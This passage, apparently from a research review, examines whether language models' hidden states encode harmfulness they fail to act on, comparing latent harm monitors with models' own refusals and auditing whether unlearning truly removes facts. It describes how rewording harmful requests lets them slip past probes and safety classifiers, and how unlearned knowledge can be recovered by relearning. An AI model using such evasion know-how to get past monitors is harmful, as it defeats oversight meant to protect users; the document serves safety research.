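The success rate of one kind of attack fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. These requests activated neither direction in the original models, so there was little recognition to link to refusal. Chua and colleagues add, mistakenly, that the loss gives almost no training signal when a state is perpendicular to the directions. For a state of length |h|, the gradient of the cosine p has length √(1 − p²)/|h|, which is largest when p is zero. A likelier reason for the small drop is that the training data contained few requests resembling these attacks.

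### A danger signal followed by a harmful answer

Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, looked for errors in which a prompt's harmfulness could be read from the model's activations but the model still helped. They studied models that skip layers for some tokens to save computation. A linear probe at the last input token separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.946 at layer 16. At layer 20, 62 of 200 harmful prompts had a positive danger score and still got a harmful answer.

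The 62 cases look like readout failures, but Li and Harris report no false-alarm rate for the score and no text-only baseline, so the probe may only have detected alarming words.

Each intervention changed whether a single layer after layer 16 processed the prompt. Skipping a layer turned six refusals into harmful answers and left another 170 refusals unchanged. Running a layer that had been skipped turned one harmful answer into a refusal. The reading at layer 16 was the same before and after each change, so it can't determine the answer by itself. But harmful answers are the errors that need explaining, and only one of these reversals started from a harmful answer.

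In another test, they copied a harmful request's layer 16 state into a harmless request about repairing security flaws. The model began with something like a refusal but then helped with the repairs. A random state of the same size didn't have this effect. This suggests that the state can trigger refusal language without replacing the task, although this is only one example.

Stronger evidence comes from restoring all the skipped layers. FlexiDepth, a layer-skipping version of Llama 3 8B, gave harmful answers to 41.7% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, but to 7.6% with every layer running. Refusals of harmless requests on XSTest also fell, from 12.0% to 7.2%, so the model hadn't just become more cautious.

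FlexiDepth skips layers only from layer 17 onward, so the prompt's states at layer 16 were the same in both conditions. Those states already held what the complete upper layers needed to refuse. With the cut at layer 16, most of the corrected errors were therefore readout failures. But they arose because the model skipped computation, and a model that runs every layer may fail for other reasons.

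### A judgment of the request or a plan to refuse

A probe can predict harmfulness by detecting the model's judgment of the request or its plan to refuse. The two usually occur together, because models refuse most openly harmful requests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, October 2026) separated them by using requests on which models disagree.

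Take two models, A and B, and keep only the requests that one refuses and the other answers. Let π_AB be the AUC with which A's harm score predicts A's own refusals on these requests, and π_BA the same for B. The test statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

If the scores depend only on the request, both models give each request the same score. Since B answers every request that A refuses, an AUC of 0.7 for A then means 0.3 for B, and Π is 0. If each model's scores perfectly predict its own decisions, both AUCs and Π are 1. For comparison, each model's probability of starting its reply with a refusal word gave a Π of 0.45.

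Mishra and colleagues applied the test to Latent Guard, a monitor that Zhao and colleagues built from their findings. Latent Guard flags a request if its hidden states are closer to the average for harmful requests than to the average for harmless ones. Across the models, Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the end of the template. This supports the original claim that the two positions hold different information. However, Π would also be near zero if all the models shared the same judgment or the same plan to refuse.

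They then tested 38 ways of reading hidden states in 15 models, using 2,248 reworded requests. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless requests as the model refused, typically about 5%. The table gives the median share of harmful requests caught.

| Detector | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 23% |
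| Linear probe, end of request | 32% |
| Text classifier using word frequencies | 24% |
| Text classifier using sentence embeddings | 33% |
| Latent Guard, end of template | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |

The probe and the two text classifiers learned from the same 4,000 examples. Hidden states from the end of the request gave the probe no overall advantage over sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the text from another model. But the probe ranked one kind of reworded request better, so the hidden states weren't entirely redundant.

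Only readings that followed the model's own decision clearly caught more than its refusals did. Every reading with a Π of at least 0.25 had a median gain of 4 to 10 percentage points, while those with a Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3. Probes at the end of the template did worse on this comparison when trained on more examples labelled for harm, as you would expect if their advantage had come from reading the model's plan to refuse.

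Much of that advantage may also come from how the study counted refusals. A program searched the replies for standard refusal phrases, so it missed refusals worded differently. Of the 135 replies to harmful requests that it counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. The 32% figure therefore understates how well the model behaved, which strengthens the case against the monitors. But it also means that the test contained relatively few of the errors at issue, those in which the model gave harmful help.

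*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports a more favourable result for a monitor that follows the harm signal through the layers. The monitor's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on adversarial prompts was 98.4, compared with 96.9 for the best separate safety model. Comparing such a monitor with the protected model's own refusals would show how much it adds. Mishra and colleagues' monitors were also almost perfect on requests from familiar sources, so tests on new wording matter too.

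### What remains of "the model knew"

A monitor's overall success rate is a poor guide to how well it does on the requests that a model wrongly answers. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured performance on those requests separately. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests in three versions with the same intent but different wording, sampled eight replies to each from Gemma 4 31B, and had other models judge whether Gemma complied.

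The harm reading at the end of the request was 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations above the level for ordinary harmless prompts when the model answered, compared with 3.1 to 4.9 when it refused. For the wording that the model answered most often, a version of Latent Guard with a 1% false-alarm rate caught 66% of the refused requests but 24% of the answered ones. Two other probes caught 21% and 22% of the answered ones. Even with a 10% false-alarm rate, Latent Guard missed half of the answered requests.

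For 344 requests, the model refused one wording and answered another. Two judges rated at least one of its answers harmful for 297 of these requests (86%), which suggests that the answered versions were not simply milder requests.

Karne also found that wording influenced a separate safety model, Qwen3Guard. Karne used only harmless requests to calculate how Qwen3Guard's hidden states change with wording, then added that change to its hidden states for harmful requests that Gemma had answered. The share of these harmful requests that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 96%. A high "harm" reading can therefore partly reflect how a request is phrased.

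Judging by the probes Karne tried, "the model knew it was harmful" reasonably describes at most a minority of these errors in Gemma. In about three quarters of them, the signal was too weak to separate the request from harmless ones at a strict threshold. These are closer to encoding failures, although a better probe might find more signal. In the remaining quarter, the harm was decodable, but we would need to intervene on those same requests to show that the model could have acted on it. FlexiDepth's errors are the best evidence here that such readout failures occur.

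### When developers want the information to be missing

*Unlearning* is training meant to make a model lose particular information, such as private data or dangerous knowledge. Developers want an encoding failure, where the information is missing from the model, but they may instead cause a readout failure, where the information remains but goes unused, and the two can look the same in the model's outputs.

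Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and found that other forgotten facts came back. Xiaoyu Xu and colleagues (2025) argued that audits should test whether unlearning can be reversed, instead of relying on the model's output. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, discusses both and checks whether the usual audit methods work on models where the answer is known.

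Kaleem taught GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B the birth cities of 108 invented people, then tried to make the models forget 48 of those facts. A comparison model never learned those 48. In other models, Kaleem deliberately hid the facts by unlearning them with the lower layers frozen, so those layers produced the same hidden states as before.

The models with hidden facts answered almost as badly as the model that had never learned them. Comparing their answers person by person gave an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.55, so the hidden facts couldn't be detected from behaviour, though they could be detected with probes and relearning. To test relearning, Kaleem fine-tuned a model on half of the forgotten people and tested it on the other half. One invented person's birth city can't be inferred from another's, so if the model recalls facts about the people it wasn't retrained on, those facts must still have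 been stored in its weights.

The next table compares Qwen3 models with the model that never learned the facts. NPO and RMU are common unlearning methods. The relearning range for hidden facts also includes GPT-2.

| Model | AUC of the last-layer probe | AUC of the relearning test |
|---|---|---|
| Facts hidden on purpose | 0.83–0.88 | 0.65–0.80 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.57–0.62 | 0.58–0.61 |
| Unlearned with RMU | 0.50 | 0.82 |

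Kaleem concludes that the two tests give different results for both methods. The results clearly differ for RMU, though there was only one RMU model. For NPO, the AUCs are nearly the same, and with 48 people, each has a standard error of about 0.06. The evidence that NPO left the facts in Qwen3's weights is therefore weak.

Relearning can reveal facts that remain in the weights without appearing in the hidden states, so the RMU result isn't a contradiction either. A developer who wants to remove a fact needs to check both the weights and the hidden states.

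Output probabilities were a third warning sign. Both methods made the correct city far less probable than it was in the never-taught model, with AUCs of 0.10 to 0.17. There is no reason to expect this from a model that never learned someone's birthplace.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) audited larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters. They trained a new output head for each layer on 80% of the questions about the forgotten material, then tested it on the other 20%. On news articles, several unlearned models reproduced almost no text in their normal output, but the new heads recovered substantial amounts of it from the hidden states. The test would be stronger if it included a model that was never taught the material, because a new head can learn the style and likely content of the answers from its training questions.

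Their relearning test has a similar problem, because it can't separate recovery from new memorisation. After 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forgotten news articles, the score for reproducing the text rose from 0.3 to 41.5 for NPO. For two other methods it reached 73.2 and 78.9, well above the 56.3 before any unlearning, so some of the increase must be new memorisation.

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a method that trains the model to defeat such probes. It cut the score after relearning to 26.8, the lowest of the methods tested. In their introduction, they describe its forgetting as perfect on a set of invented author biographies, but they measured a leakage score of 13.0, compared with 26.7 before unlearning. Over 64 sampled answers, the score was still 73.7, down from 84.3.

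In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) compared a model's hidden states before and after unlearning. They found that forgotten data remained linearly decodable, and that models whose states before and after unlearning shared more of this information were more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the data. The remaining information is therefore a practical concern, even if the model no longer uses it in ordinary answers.

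### What a monitor can use

A readout failure leaves a signal in the hidden states that a monitor could use to stop a harmful reply. An encoding failure leaves no such signal, so developers need to train the model further or add a separate classifier that learns from the text. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests, each in several wordings. This raised the share of new harmful requests it caught, among those Gemma had answered, from 24% to 89%, but also raised false alarms on harmless requests with alarming words from 0.4% to 9%.

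Even a strong signal can mislead people monitoring a model if the model doesn't use it. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed their internal harm readings. A monitor based on these readings can therefore still screen requests after the model stops refusing, but developers can't use it to detect that the model's behaviour has changed. The date probe had the same weakness, since removing its directions hardly affected the answers. Post-training can also change which decodable information a model reports.

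Readings at the end of the template have the opposite weakness. They track whether the model is going to refuse, so they can detect when that changes, but they tend to miss harmful requests that the model readily answers. Developers who use either kind of monitor should recheck the model's replies after every round of training and measure how many harmful requests the monitor catches among those the model answers.
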